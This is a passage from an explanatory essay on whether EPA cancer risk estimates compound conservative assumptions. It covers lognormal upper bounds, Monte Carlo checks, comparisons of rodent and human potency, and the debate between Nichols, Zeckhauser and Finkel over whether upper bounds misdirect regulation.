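A percentile gives the chance that an estimate is too low, but not the size of the errors. Nichols and Zeckhauser's multiple of 32 was relative to the expected value. The expected value, or mean, of a lognormal quantity is m × exp(σ<sup>2</sup>/2). Because σ is squared, the mean eventually grows faster than the 95th percentile as uncertainty increases.

Finkel illustrated this with three independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 100. If each has a median of 1, the sum of the three σ's is 6.91 and the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is 3.99. This gives:

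- the 95th percentile of the product: exp(1.645 × 3.99), or about 700
- the mean of the product: exp(3.99<sup>2</sup>/2), or about 2,800
- the product of the three 95th percentiles: exp(1.645 × 6.91), or about 86,000

The multiplied bound is about 30 times the mean, so the critics are right that it exaggerates. But an official who removed the compounding and used the true 95th percentile would get only a quarter of the mean. That figure would probably overestimate the risk, yet it would understate the expected number of cancers by a factor of four. Finkel added that even multiplying three 90th percentiles would be barely conservative relative to the mean. Their product is about 7,000, or 2.5 times the mean.

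The mean of a lognormal quantity exceeds its 95th percentile when σ<sup>2</sup>/2 is greater than 1.645σ, or when σ is above about 3.3. At that point the quantity is uncertain by a factor of more than 700 in each direction. The product of Finkel's three factors is uncertain enough to meet this condition, though none of the factors is on its own.

The same formulas limit how far a 95th percentile can exceed the mean. The ratio between them is exp(1.645σ − σ<sup>2</sup>/2), which peaks at about 3.9 when σ is 1.645. Three independent lognormal factors at their 95th percentiles can therefore multiply to at most 58 times the expected value, and five to at most about 870 times. Nichols and Zeckhauser assume that each factor is doubled, which is well within the limit because it requires uncertainty by a factor of only about 2.7. But a few 95th percentiles cannot by themselves exaggerate a risk tens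 of thousands of times. For that, an assessor would have to adopt some assumption, such as a dose-response curve, that he or she thought very unlikely to be right.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposed measuring compounding in two ways, by the percentile at which the multiplied estimate falls and by the ratio of that estimate to the product's value at the intended percentile. If assessors set every factor at its 95th percentile, for example, the second measure divides the result by the product's own 95th percentile. The table applies both measures to sets of three independent lognormal factors and also gives the ratio of the estimate to the mean.

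| Uncertainty in the three factors | Percentile of the multiplied bound | Bound divided by true 95th percentile | Bound divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 each | 99.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Factor of 10 each | 99.8 | 11 | 40 |
| Factor of 100 each | 99.8 | 120 | 30 |
| Factors of 100, 2 and 2 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 8.6 |

The bound is at the same percentile in the first three rows, but it ranges from about twice the true 95th percentile to 120 times it. A critic who quotes only the percentile has therefore not shown that the exaggeration is large, since it may be only a factor of 2.

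Finkel's comparison is also weak because the mean depends heavily on extreme values. In his case, the product has only a 1 in 460 chance of exceeding 86,000, but values above that point supply 87 percent of the mean. No one has data on that part of the distribution. If the product is one person's risk, some of those values are also impossible, because a probability cannot be greater than 1. Suppose the median risk is 1 in 100,000. Cancer would be certain at 100,000 times the median, and if an assessor caps the distribution there, the mean falls from 2,800 times the median to about 580 times, which is below the 95th percentile. If the median risk is 1 in a million, the capped mean is about 1,100 times the median, which is still above the 95th percentile. Finkel's conclusion therefore holds for very small median risks but can fail for larger ones.

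Agencies have also overlooked that ceiling. When EPA classified spent wood-preserving chemicals as hazardous waste, it listed a separate groundwater risk for each contaminant. Belzer added these risks and got an excess lifetime risk of 42. Taken literally, this total means that a person exposed to the diluted waste would die of cancer about every two years for 70 years. Each figure relied on a formula that works only when the risk is small.

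### Doubt about a risk and variation among people

A percentile of risk can express uncertainty about the risk or differences among the people who face it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chemical causes cancer in humans, and that if it does, everyone exposed faces a risk of 2 in 100,000. Or suppose scientists know that it causes cancer, but only half the people drink from contaminated wells, and those people face a risk of 2 in 100,000. The average risk is 1 in 100,000 in both cases. But in the second case half the people actually face the higher risk, while in the first it is possible that nobody does. Research could resolve the uncertainty in the first case, but in the second it could only show who is at risk.

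When several high values are multiplied, each one makes the combination less likely to be true if the values are for uncertain quantities, but makes it apply to fewer people if they are for habits and circumstances. Belzer's drinking-water example is of the second kind. Assessors assumed that an adult drinks 2 litres of tap water a day, all from the contaminated source, for 70 years. According to Belzer, the average adult drank 1.4 litres of all beverages a day, less than half of it water, spent more than half of their waking hours away from home, and stayed nine years at one address. He calculated that the three assumptions together exceeded average exposure by a factor of more than 50. The 70-year assumption contributes most, at nearly eight times the average stay. Superfund's later assumption of 30 years would cut the total by more than half.

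Whether this is an exaggeration depends on what an official wants to know. If a family moves out after nine years, its own risk falls, but the next family drinks the same water. An assessor who is counting cancers, regardless of who gets them, can assume a permanent resident without overstating the total. Finkel credited this point to L. Daniel Maxim, a risk consultant who otherwise criticised conservative assumptions. The argument doesn't justify assuming 2 litres a day, which would overstate the total as well.

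Potency estimates usually treat everyone as equally susceptible. Finkel cited a preliminary study of his own suggesting that about 5 percent of people might be 25 times more susceptible to carcinogens than the typical person, and another 5 percent 25 times less. If susceptibility follows a lognormal distribution with that spread, its mean is about seven times its median. A potency estimate that was exactly right for the typical person would then understate the average risk across the population by a factor of seven. In Finkel's three-factor example, correcting for this would reduce the exaggeration from 30 times the mean to about 4 times. The evidence for such a wide spread was tentative, but the example shows that calculations of compounding account only for the factors that assessors include.

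### Simulations

Assessors can test for compounding at real sites with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of risk, and the assessor can see where the official estimate falls within it.

EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, guidance from the agency's Region III office, includes an example from about 1993 by R. L. Smith. Chemicals that evaporate easily had spread from a Superfund site into household wells, and people were drinking the water and inhaling the vapour in the shower. EPA's single estimate of the lifetime cancer risk was 1.14 in 1,000, more than ten times the top of the range it generally accepts. Smith replaced each exposure assumption with a distribution and ran 5,000 simulations. EPA's estimate fell between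 the 95th and 99th percentiles of the simulated risks, which EPA called "appropriately protective as intended".

In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), Burmaster and Harris wrote that EPA had set two goals for a cleaned-up site: the remaining cancer risk should fall within the accepted range, and no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the clean-up goal. They argued that the agency's guidance on methods and exposure assumptions compounded so many conservative choices that it required much more protection than these goals did. At Smith's site, though, between 1 and 5 percent of simulated exposures led to a higher risk than the official estimate. That is somewhat stricter than the 5 to 10 percent goal but far less extreme than the results critics calculated by multiplying five 95th percentiles, partly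 because Superfund mixes high and average assumptions.

Smith's simulation could not detect compounding between exposure and potency, because it used a fixed value for potency. The regional office made fixed potency values the general rule, and accepted distributions only if EPA's research office had already approved them. The percentiles therefore mostly describe differences in exposure, and leave out any exaggeration from the confidence limit or the scaling from animals. EPA also warned that the available software treated ignorance as variation, for example by handling doubt about how often people trespass on a site the same way as differences in body weight. It added that assessors seldom knew how the factors were correlated, and that the extremes of the results were very sensitive to the shape of the distributions they chose.

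Cullen applied her measures to five published simulations. Compounding was dramatic in some and less notable in others, as expected from the formulas. In its 2004 paper, EPA rejected the general charge that combining high values gives unreasonable results. It said it aimed for roughly the 90th percentile or above and now used high values more for exposure than for potency. It also cited a 1994 National Research Council report that found little empirical evidence that EPA's estimates were markedly above the 95th or 99th percentiles statisticians conventionally use.

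Combining best estimates can instead understate risk. In 1987 EPA cut its potency estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It relied on an industry model of how mice and people process the chemical, and used a best estimate for each of the 46 biological quantities the model required. Finkel reports that two government scientists, Portier and Kaplan, then ran the model 1,000 times, drawing each quantity at random from its plausible range to reflect both uncertainty and variation. The 95th percentile of their results was more than ten times EPA's new estimate and higher than its old one.

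## How the estimates compare with human cancer data

Simulations show where an official estimate falls among the values that assessors think possible, but not whether those values are right. A more direct test is to estimate a chemical's potency from cancers in people and compare it with the potency predicted from rats or mice.

Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988), in *Correlation Between Carcinogenic Potency of Chemicals in Animals and Humans*, compared potency in animals and humans for 23 substances, including cigarette smoke, asbestos, benzene and several medicines. They used every substance that had reasonably strong evidence of causing cancer in humans or animals and enough data to calculate its potency in both. They measured potency by the TD25, the daily dose that causes cancer in a quarter of those who would otherwise not get it.

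According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), they also analysed the animal data in many ways, varying the rule for scaling doses, counting malignant tumours with and without benign ones, and using studies separately or averaging them. Almost every method gave animal potencies that correlated strongly with the human ones. The highest rank correlation was 0.9, where 1 would mean that both sets of data put the substances in the same order.

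This is good evidence that animal tests can rank carcinogens roughly. It doesn't show that the estimates are at the right level, because multiplying all of them by 100 would leave the order unchanged. A rough ranking is also fairly easy, because potency varies by a factor of nearly 10 million among chemicals tested in rodents. The National Research Council warned that a prediction from one species to another can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. With errors that large, an assessor can separate the strongest carcinogens from the weakest but can't reliably rank two whose potencies differ by a factor of ten.

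Some of the agreement between species may come from the design of the tests. Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993), in *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?*, discussed this problem for rats and mice. Laboratories test at about the highest dose the animals can tolerate. If some animals get tumours and others don't, the calculated potency has to fall in a narrow range set by that dose. Rats and mice tolerate similar doses, so the potencies calculated from them are similar too. The same may be true of cancer drugs in people, since doctors also choose those doses by toxicity. The objection is weaker for asbestos or benzene, because nobody set workers' exposure at the highest level they could tolerate.

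### Whether the scaling from animals is too high

In *Predicting the Carcinogenicity of Chemicals in Humans from Rodent Bioassay Data*, Goodman and Wilson (1991) used the same comparison to examine how high the estimates were. They found that the ratio between human and rodent potencies centred on 1 when doses were expressed per kilogram of body weight. EPA's surface-area rule multiplied rat potencies by about 6 and mouse potencies by about 13, but a ratio of 1 fitted the data better than either. Goodman and Wilson could not judge how reliable the human figures were, because Allen and colleagues had not published their detailed calculations.

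Finkel cited the same study in EPA's defence, writing that the agency's conservative procedures agreed fairly well, on average, with the potencies seen in people. The two readings are hard to reconcile, because if scaling by body weight gives the right estimate for a typical chemical, scaling by surface area gives one that is too high, unless some other step lowers it.

An estimate that is too high for a typical chemical may still be close to the expected value. Goodman and Wilson described the ratios of human to rodent potency as lognormal, with a standard deviation of ln(5) on the logarithmic scale. If so, human potency is within a factor of 5 of the rodent figure for about two-thirds of chemicals, and within a factor of 23 for 95 percent. The median ratio is 1, but the mean is exp[(ln 5)<sup>2</sup>/2], or about 3.7. An assessor who wanted the expected human potency would therefore multiply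 the rodent figure by 3.7.

| Scaling rule | Factor for rats | Rat factor divided by mean ratio | Factor for mice | Mouse factor divided by mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Surface area (EPA, 1986) | 6 | 1.6 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Body weight to the power 3/4 (EPA, 2005) | 4 | 1.0 | 7 | 1.9 |

By this standard, the surface-area rule exaggerates human potency only modestly when applied to rat data, and the 2005 rule hardly at all. An assessor who multiplied best-fit rat potencies by 6 would still underestimate the human potency of about 1 chemical in 7. Some of the spread in the ratios must come from errors in the human data, such as poor records of what workers breathed. If so, the true differences between species are smaller and the mean ratio is below 3.7.

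Other evidence for the 3/4 power comes mostly from short exposures, small animals and effects other than cancer. In a 2004 paper for EPA, the consultancy Gradient recommended the 3/4 power as the default, but it called the support "not entirely robust" and did not rule out scaling by surface area.

### Chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but perhaps not in people

The 23 substances are a small and unusual set. Finkel expected critics to object that the comparison excluded rodent carcinogens with no evidence of harm to people. Risk estimates are most likely to be exaggerated for those chemicals, and there are many of them. In US government tests of 266 chemicals, about half caused tumours in at least one group of rats or mice.

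Ennever and colleagues listed 29 chemicals for which at least one human study had found no evidence of cancer. Of the 20 with rodent results, 19 had tested positive, so they concluded that rodent tests were very poor at identifying chemicals that are harmless to people. Goodman and Wilson instead asked how many cancers the human studies should have found if the rodent potencies were right. For 18 of 22 chemicals, the human results were consistent with the prediction. Two chemicals lacked enough human data, and the other two conflicted with the prediction, although one had problems with its rodent test and the other with its human exposure data.

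This supports rodent tests less than it seems to, because a negative human study counted as consistent with them if the rodent potency predicted no extra cases in a group of that size at that exposure. A study of a chemical that posed no risk to people would meet this criterion just as easily.

Even a close match between human and animal estimates can mislead, as petrol illustrates. Goodman and Wilson used a group of petroleum workers with at least 20 years' exposure. Of these workers, 0.15 percent had died of kidney cancer, compared with an expected 0.071 percent. From this they calculated an upper limit on potency of 2.8 in 10,000 per milligram per kilogram per day. For male rats breathing petrol vapour, they got 4.2 in 10,000. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the rat tumours may depend on alpha-2u-globulin, the male-rat protein that Finkel described. The protein collects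 in droplets in the kidney, and the damaged tissue grows new cells.

Tissue damage and regrowth can also make a straight line misleading in species that do share the mechanism. In a working paper on revising its guidelines in the early 1990s, EPA reasoned that a chemical that causes cancer by injuring tissue might cause none at doses too low to injure it. A straight line would still predict some cancer at those doses. Goodman and Wilson thought such thresholds might matter more in rodent tests than scientists had realised. The review *Cell proliferation and carcinogenesis* (2024) is more critical and describes the results of long-term rodent tests as "frequently not predictive of effects in humans".

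Scientists have identified so few chemicals that definitely do not cause cancer in people that nobody can count how often rodents and people disagree, but they can compare rats with mice. In the same 266 tests, the results for rats and mice agreed for 74 percent of chemicals. If the results had been unrelated, they would still have agreed for about 53 percent, given how many chemicals were positive in each species. Mouse liver tumours, which had troubled many commenters on EPA's draft guidelines, were a particularly poor guide to cancer in rats for compounds containing chlorine. Of 31 such compounds that caused these tumours, only 14 caused cancer in rats, compared with 60 of 86 other compounds.

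For some chemicals, metabolism may explain the difference. Upper-bound potency estimates for 1,3-butadiene, an industrial gas, are much higher when based on mice than on rats. *Use of Biomarker Data and Relative Potencies of Mutagenic Metabolites* (2022) reports that scientists generally attribute this to differences in how the two species activate and detoxify the gas. If people process it more as rats do, the mouse-based estimate is too high for people.

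The evidence on acrylamide, which forms in starchy food during frying and baking, is harder to interpret. Acrylamide causes tumours in several organs in rats and mice, and the European Food Safety Authority concluded from the animal data that people's exposure was a concern. But according to *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* (2020), it also concluded that human studies did not indicate that acrylamide causes cancer. The animal data may exaggerate the risk, or the risk may be too small for studies of diet to detect.

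The upward error from EPA's preference for the most sensitive animals grows as laboratories do more tests. Crouch and Omenn (2012), in *Ratcheting up cancer potency estimates*, likened the resulting figure to an extreme-value statistic, such as the largest of several random draws. If about two-thirds of tests of a chemical give a potency within a factor of 2 of the true value, the highest of 4 tests will typically be about twice the true value, and the highest of 16 about 3.4 times. A well-studied chemical would therefore look more dangerous than an equally potent one with few tests.

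### Whether a straight line is always the highest estimate

Both EPA and its critics usually treated the straight line as the highest plausible curve at low doses. According to Finkel, nobody had tried to check this until Bailar and colleagues published *One-Hit Models of Carcinogenesis: Conservative or Not?* in 1988. They fitted curves to animal test results and found that, for a significant number of chemicals, a curve steeper at low doses than at high ones fitted better than a straight line.

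Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, causes liver cancer in people and is their clearest case. The original experiment exposed animals to 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million. A straight line fitted to those two groups and the untreated animals gives a potency nine times lower than a line fitted to eight groups exposed to between 0 and 200 parts per million.

Vinyl chloride causes damage only after an enzyme system converts it into another chemical, and that system can handle only so much at once. If the system reaches half its maximum rate at 300 parts per million, then at 2,500 parts per million the body converts only about a ninth as much of the gas, per part per million, as it does at very low concentrations. The extra gas adds to the measured dose but causes little extra cancer, so the estimated potency is too low. An upper confidence limit that raised the estimate threefold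 would not make up for this.

Similar errors could easily go unnoticed, because laboratories rarely test doses as low as a tenth of the maximum. Bailar and colleagues gave five other biological reasons why tumour rates might level off at high doses. But their evidence concerns laboratory doses, and a curve that flattens at the top of that range can still have a threshold far below it, at the doses people receive. So the straight line isn't always the highest estimate, but nobody knows how often it is too low at ordinary exposures.

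Finkel gave another example of how unpredictable the corrections can be. Swenberg and colleagues, at an institute funded by the chemical industry, redrew the dose-response curves for three chemicals using damage to DNA instead of tumour counts. One curve stayed linear. Another became steeper at high doses, which might justify a lower estimate of risk at human doses, and the third became steeper at low doses, which might justify a higher one.

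### Methylene chloride

Vinyl chloride shows why it can help to know how much of a chemical the body converts into a harmful form. The industry model behind EPA's 1987 estimate for methylene chloride was meant to calculate this internal dose by tracking the solvent through the tissues of mice and people. It needed 23 quantities for each species, including organ weights, blood flow, and the speed at which enzymes act on the chemical. The industry scientists argued that their results justified cutting the potency estimate by a factor of 144. Because EPA rejected some of their assumptions, it cut the estimate by a factor of only 8.8.

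Some of the quantities were hard to measure in mice, and scientists had to infer some of the values for humans from mice. Most of the values for humans also vary from person to person. When Portier and Kaplan's reanalysis allowed for this, the 95th percentile of potency was about 1.5 times EPA's original figure and 13 times its revised one.

Finkel inferred that if EPA wanted a 95th-percentile estimate, it should have raised its figure by half instead of cutting it. That is a fair criticism of presenting the new figure as an upper bound. But the reanalysis doesn't show that methylene chloride is more dangerous than EPA first thought, because a 95th percentile is supposed to be higher than the likely value.

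By a rough calculation, if the results were lognormal and EPA's revised figure was their median, the original figure was at about the 92nd percentile. The mean, or expected value, was 3.4 times the revised figure, so the original was about 2.6 times the mean. EPA would then have replaced an estimate above the mean with one that was below it by a slightly larger factor. Portier and Kaplan's results also depend on the model being right.

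### What the estimates leave out

Some errors come from what assessors leave out. For many years they usually counted only direct exposures, such as drinking contaminated water. Later research suggested that people could take in more of some chemicals by breathing the vapour from a hot shower than by drinking the same water. People may also get more dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste, from vegetables and milk than from the air. Assessors can correct these errors, and by about 1993 the Superfund estimate that Smith tested included shower vapour.

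Assessors also normally add the risks of different chemicals, although some combinations are more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. Among asbestos workers who smoked, the cancer rate was more than three times the figure predicted by adding the risks of asbestos and smoking.

Differences in susceptibility are harder to correct for. Finkel's preliminary study implied that the most susceptible 1 percent of people might be about 100 times as susceptible as the typical person, and a separate study of the biological processes involved in cancer gave some support for a range that wide. How this affects a risk estimate depends on where laboratory rodents fall in the human range, which scientists did not know. If the rodents are as sensitive as a person at the 95th percentile, the estimate is about four times the average human risk but only a quarter of the risk to the most sensitive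 1 percent. If they are as sensitive as the typical person, the estimate is a seventh of the average human risk and about a fiftieth of the risk to the most sensitive 2.5 percent.

However, an assessor should not simply multiply every estimate by seven. Allen and colleagues calculated potency from cancers among workers, including the more susceptible ones, so their comparison with rodents already includes some of the effect of human variation. But it leaves out children and people too ill to work.

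Standard animal tests also miss early life, because they typically start when rodents are about eight weeks old and young adults. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* (2022) reports that, for chemicals that do most of their harm during development, predictions are more accurate when treatment starts before birth. For some carcinogens that damage DNA, EPA has applied its extra factors for childhood exposure since 2005, but these don't cover exposure before birth.

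### A recent comparison for drinking water

Chlorine kills dangerous microbes in drinking water but also forms by-products, some of which cause cancer in animals. *Analysis of Cumulative Cancer Risk Associated with Disinfection Byproducts* (Evans, Campbell and Naidenko, 2020) estimated the cancer risk from these by-products in US water in two ways. All three researchers worked for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter limits on chemicals.

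| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of lifetime risk | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests, standard adult assumptions | 0.7 in 10,000 | 0.35 to 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Animal tests, with high water intake and extra weight for childhood | 2.9 in 10,000 | 1.7 to 6.2 in 10,000 |
| Studies of bladder cancer in people | 30 in 10,000 | 2.1 to 57 in 10,000 |

The central estimate from human data is about 23 times the upper end of the standard animal-based range, and still about five times the upper end after the adjustments for children and water intake. If the human estimate is right, the animal-based method missed most of the risk, even though it is considered conservative.

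That is uncertain for several reasons. Smoking and arsenic also cause bladder cancer and may have affected the human studies. The animals developed tumours in organs other than the bladder. The animal-based estimate also covered only 13 by-products, while people drink a mixture that may contain more than a thousand. This difference could explain a large gap even if every potency estimated from animals were correct.

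The human range also overlaps with the adjusted animal range. Evans and colleagues attributed 6,800 bladder cancers a year to the by-products, while EPA's best estimates ran from 731 to 6,720, depending on the method. Spread over the 279 million people on community water systems, 731 cases a year is a risk of about 1.8 in 10,000 over 70 years, within the adjusted animal range. So the human data could mean the animal-based estimate is far too low or about right, but they give little reason to think it is too high.

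For some other mixtures, scientists can use human data to calibrate the animal tests. *Mutagenicity and carcinogenicity of combustion emissions are impacted more by combustor technology* (2022) describes extracts of combustion emissions whose potency on mouse skin varies by a factor of about 1,000. Their lung cancer risk in people varies just as widely and is strongly associated with their potency on mouse skin. Scientists can therefore estimate the human risk of another emission from its effect on mice, without a general rule for scaling between species.

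### Which errors are known

The best-supported reasons that estimates are too high are that assessors choose the highest result from several tests and count tumours that arise through a process people do not share. Surface-area scaling also appears to overstate the risk for a typical chemical, though it overstates the expected value much less. Estimates can be too low when laboratories test only doses that overwhelm the body's enzymes, or when assessors overlook a route of exposure or a sensitive group.

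An assessor can't count on these errors to cancel out, because they affect different chemicals. The estimate for petrol may describe a risk that does not exist, while an estimate for vinyl chloride based on the original high doses would be nine times too low.

Goodman and Wilson stressed that they were comparing species at similarly high doses, so the risk at ordinary exposures remains largely untested. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 25,000 times smaller than the 1 in 4 risk at the TD25, so even an exact match between humans and rodents at the TD25 would not show which dose-response curve to use at everyday doses.

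## The argument that upper bounds misdirect regulation

Because the errors in cancer estimates affect different chemicals, they can change which chemical looks most dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser built their case against upper bounds on this problem, which they called "asymmetric conservatism". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators can't control every hazard, so they use risk estimates to decide where to spend money and attention.
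2. If every estimate is too high by the same multiple, the hazards stay in the right order. If the multiples differ, the order can change.
3. Conservative methods exaggerate a hazard more when scientists know less about it.
4. Regulators therefore tend to spend too much on poorly understood hazards and too little on well-understood ones.

The result is misallocation, which means spending effort on one hazard when the same effort on another would prevent more expected harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser called it an open question whether conservative estimates make the public less safe overall, but said the estimates might well raise both costs and total risk.

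In their main example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. If A causes 20 expected cancers and B causes 10, the regulator sees estimates of 40 and 100. If it can afford to remove only one, it removes B and prevents 10 cancers, when removing A would have prevented 20. If assessors had overstated both risks tenfold, the estimates would have been 200 and 100, and the regulator would have removed A.

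The order reverses only if the exaggerations differ by a larger factor than the true risks do. Here assessors exaggerate B's risk five times as much as A's, while A is only twice as dangerous as B. If A caused 60 cancers instead of 20, the estimates would be 120 and 100, and A would still rank first. Cancer potencies vary so widely that a fivefold difference in exaggeration would reorder neighbours on a long list but leave the top and bottom mostly unchanged.

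The mistake is worse when the two substances are substitutes, such as competing pesticides. Suppose A and B each treat half of a crop, and farmers switch to A when the regulator bans B. Cancers then rise from 30 to 40. *Hazards: Technology and Fairness*, a National Academies Press book, suggests that the ban on the sweetener cyclamate may have had a similar effect, because people used more saccharin. But the risks of both sweeteners were very uncertain, so it is hard to tell whether the switch did any harm.

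### Where the unequal exaggeration comes from

The White House science office in 1984 and EPA in 1986 tried to make agencies' methods of estimating risk more consistent. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought consistency was useful but insufficient, because the same conservative rule can exaggerate one risk more than another. A rule that counts benign tumours raises the estimate most for chemicals that cause mainly benign ones. A rule for scaling doses from mice to people raises estimates based on mouse data by a factor of 13 but doesn't affect estimates based on data from exposed workers.

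The Rutgers law professor Howard Latin defended protective assumptions in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), but like critics of the old methods, he found that assessors applied them erratically. They made cautious assumptions on some uncertain questions, but used a middle position, a best guess or a convenient method on others. According to Latin, the agencies had never explained why.

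Finkel also accepted this part of the argument. He pointed out that officials might unknowingly be comparing an estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with one that has a 1 in 10 chance. In a shorter version of his article, *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, he called the distortion of priorities the fundamental logical flaw of conservatism.

Exaggeration differs most between carcinogens and hazards whose victims can be counted. Americans know quite accurately how many people die in car accidents, so nobody can exaggerate the benefit of air bags very much. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that in the debate over air bags, people considered estimates very far apart if they differed by a factor of two. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more, which left much more room for exaggeration. So even if assessors exaggerated the risk of every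 carcinogen equally, officials who compared cancer with car accidents would still be misled.

The claim that exaggeration grows with uncertainty holds only up to a point for a lognormal quantity. As uncertainty increases, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the expected value rises to at most about 3.9, then falls. A single lognormal 95th percentile therefore can't overstate B tenfold, but several multiplied together could, and so could an assumption that is very unlikely to be true.

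### Lead and benzene in petrol

In 1985 EPA decided to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. It estimated that a sharp reduction would spare 150,000 children from potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. It valued these and other benefits at at least three times the cost. Critics replied that petrol with less lead was likely to contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

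EPA had estimated the two risks in very different ways. For benzene, it took the risk among heavily exposed workers, some of them Turkish shoemakers who used the chemical at home, extrapolated it in a straight line to lower exposures, and applied the result to the entire US population.

For lead, EPA counted only effects that studies had found in people at or near current exposures. It left out any harm to children whose blood lead was below the level the Centers for Disease Control considered potentially dangerous, although many studies suggested that such harm occurred. The disputed levels were about half those at which scientists agreed that lead did serious damage. EPA's estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the study that linked lead to blood pressure had found a statistically significant effect only in men, and the best data on heart disease came from white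 men of those ages.

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that if EPA had treated lead as it treated carcinogens, it would have extended the results to women, other races and other ages, and its estimate would have been many times higher. By their standard, EPA should have raised its estimate for lead, so their complaint was not simply that official figures were too high.

They worried that this mismatch might have led EPA to leave the lead in petrol to avoid an exaggerated risk from benzene. EPA didn't do so, for two reasons. Even with conservative methods, it expected benzene from service stations to cause fewer than four cancers a year. Further analysis indicated that cutting lead would probably reduce benzene emissions overall, because some drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars designed for unleaded, which ruined the catalytic converters that clean the exhaust.

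The case is good evidence that EPA's methods were unequal, but not that they misdirected regulation. The estimate of deaths from lead was more than 1,000 times the estimate of cancers from benzene, so EPA could greatly exaggerate benzene's risk and lead would still rank higher. Nichols and Zeckhauser called this a happy ending and warned that the next comparison might be closer.

### A known risk and an uncertain one

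Some defenders of upper bounds argued that because people are averse to risk, officials should rely on the high end of a range of estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered with a choice between two chemicals. The first is known to give a person a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. The second has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each year of exposure.

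An official who compares worst cases will choose the first chemical, because 1 in 10,000 is lower than 1 in 1,000. But the annual probability of getting cancer from the second is 0.05 × (1 in 1,000), or 1 in 20,000, so the apparently cautious choice doubles a person's risk of cancer.

The example applies to officials who assume the worst, not to those who use a strict 95th percentile. The second chemical's 95th percentile is zero, since there is a 95 percent chance that it does nothing. The result also depends on the second chemical's chance of being dangerous. If that chance were above 10 percent, the first chemical would be safer.

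Risk aversion doesn't change which chemical one person should choose. Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay extra because insurance changes the outcome of a fire by covering the loss. Both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer, so a person who wants to avoid cancer should choose the chemical less likely to cause it.

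Finkel thought this way of averaging ignored something people care about. He wrote that a coin flip for a loaf of bread is not the same as half a loaf, and that citizens might likewise want to know whether they face "half a risk" or "half a chance at double the risk". He cited psychological research showing that people don't treat probabilities as numbers to be averaged. But the bread is a poor comparison, because half a loaf is an outcome between a whole loaf and none, while a person either gets cancer or doesn't.

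For a whole population, though, the two chemicals lead to different outcomes. If a million people are exposed, the first causes about 100 cancers every year. The second has a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000 a year and a 95 percent chance of causing none, for an average of 50. (Nichols and Zeckhauser gave 10 and 100 for a million people, which is ten times too low for the risks they stated, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Someone who thinks mass deaths are especially bad might prefer the first chemical, even though it causes twice as many cancers on average.

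People make this argument most often about nuclear power. Some have proposed that the loss from an accident rises with the square of the number killed, which would make one accident that kills 1,000 people as bad as a million separate deaths. By that rule, the expected loss is 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, for the first pesticide and 0.05 × 1,000<sup>2</sup>, or 50,000, for the second, so the first is much better.

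Nichols and Zeckhauser were extremely sceptical that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 in separate incidents. Even if they are, officials can give mass deaths more weight in their decisions without inflating the probability of those deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser also considered the question largely irrelevant to environmental carcinogens, most of which cause relatively few, widely scattered cancers. That the cancers are scattered addresses worries about public shock or the collapse of a community, but someone who applied the square rule to total deaths from one mistaken approval would still prefer the first pesticide.

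They gave a similar answer to people who consider cancer a worse death than a heart attack. A school official who cares most about poor pupils should give their progress more weight rather than overstate how much a reading programme helps them. It's also unclear that cancer deserves extra weight. It tends to kill people later in life than car accidents do, and a 20-year-old might reasonably prefer a lower risk of dying on the road.

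### Deciding on expected values

Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that scientists report a range of estimates and how likely each one is to be correct. Officials would then base most decisions on the expected value. In their article's opening example, officials would use a risk estimate of 1.9 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Two estimates would then differ because the hazards probably differed, not because assessors had exaggerated one more than the other.

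They hoped this would also make officials take the figures more seriously. An official who knows that assessors inflate their estimates may start to discount all the estimates and rely instead on what an industry can afford or on short-term politics.

They admitted that nobody could yet apply the method fully. Scientists knew too little about the effects of low doses, or about the differences between animals and people, to calculate the probabilities objectively. Until they knew more, the only option was to ask several experts for their subjective probabilities.

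Finkel could hardly imagine a method more dependent on policy choices disguised as science, because the result would depend on whether experts thought a new theory was half as likely as the old one or ten times as likely. The weights do matter. If experts give the higher figure in the opening case a probability of 30 percent instead of 10, the expected value rises from 1.9 to 3.7 in 100,000. But an official who uses only the upper bound, 10 in 100,000, also makes a judgment about probability, and a more extreme one, because this in effect treats the higher figure as certain.

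Finkel also objected that an average can describe something impossible, since no chemical has "half a threshold". But an average can be useful without being a possible result. The expected value of a die roll is 3.5, which is the right figure for betting on the total of many rolls. Finkel accepted that acting on such averages might be efficient over the long run in special cases, and regulating hundreds of chemicals may be one.

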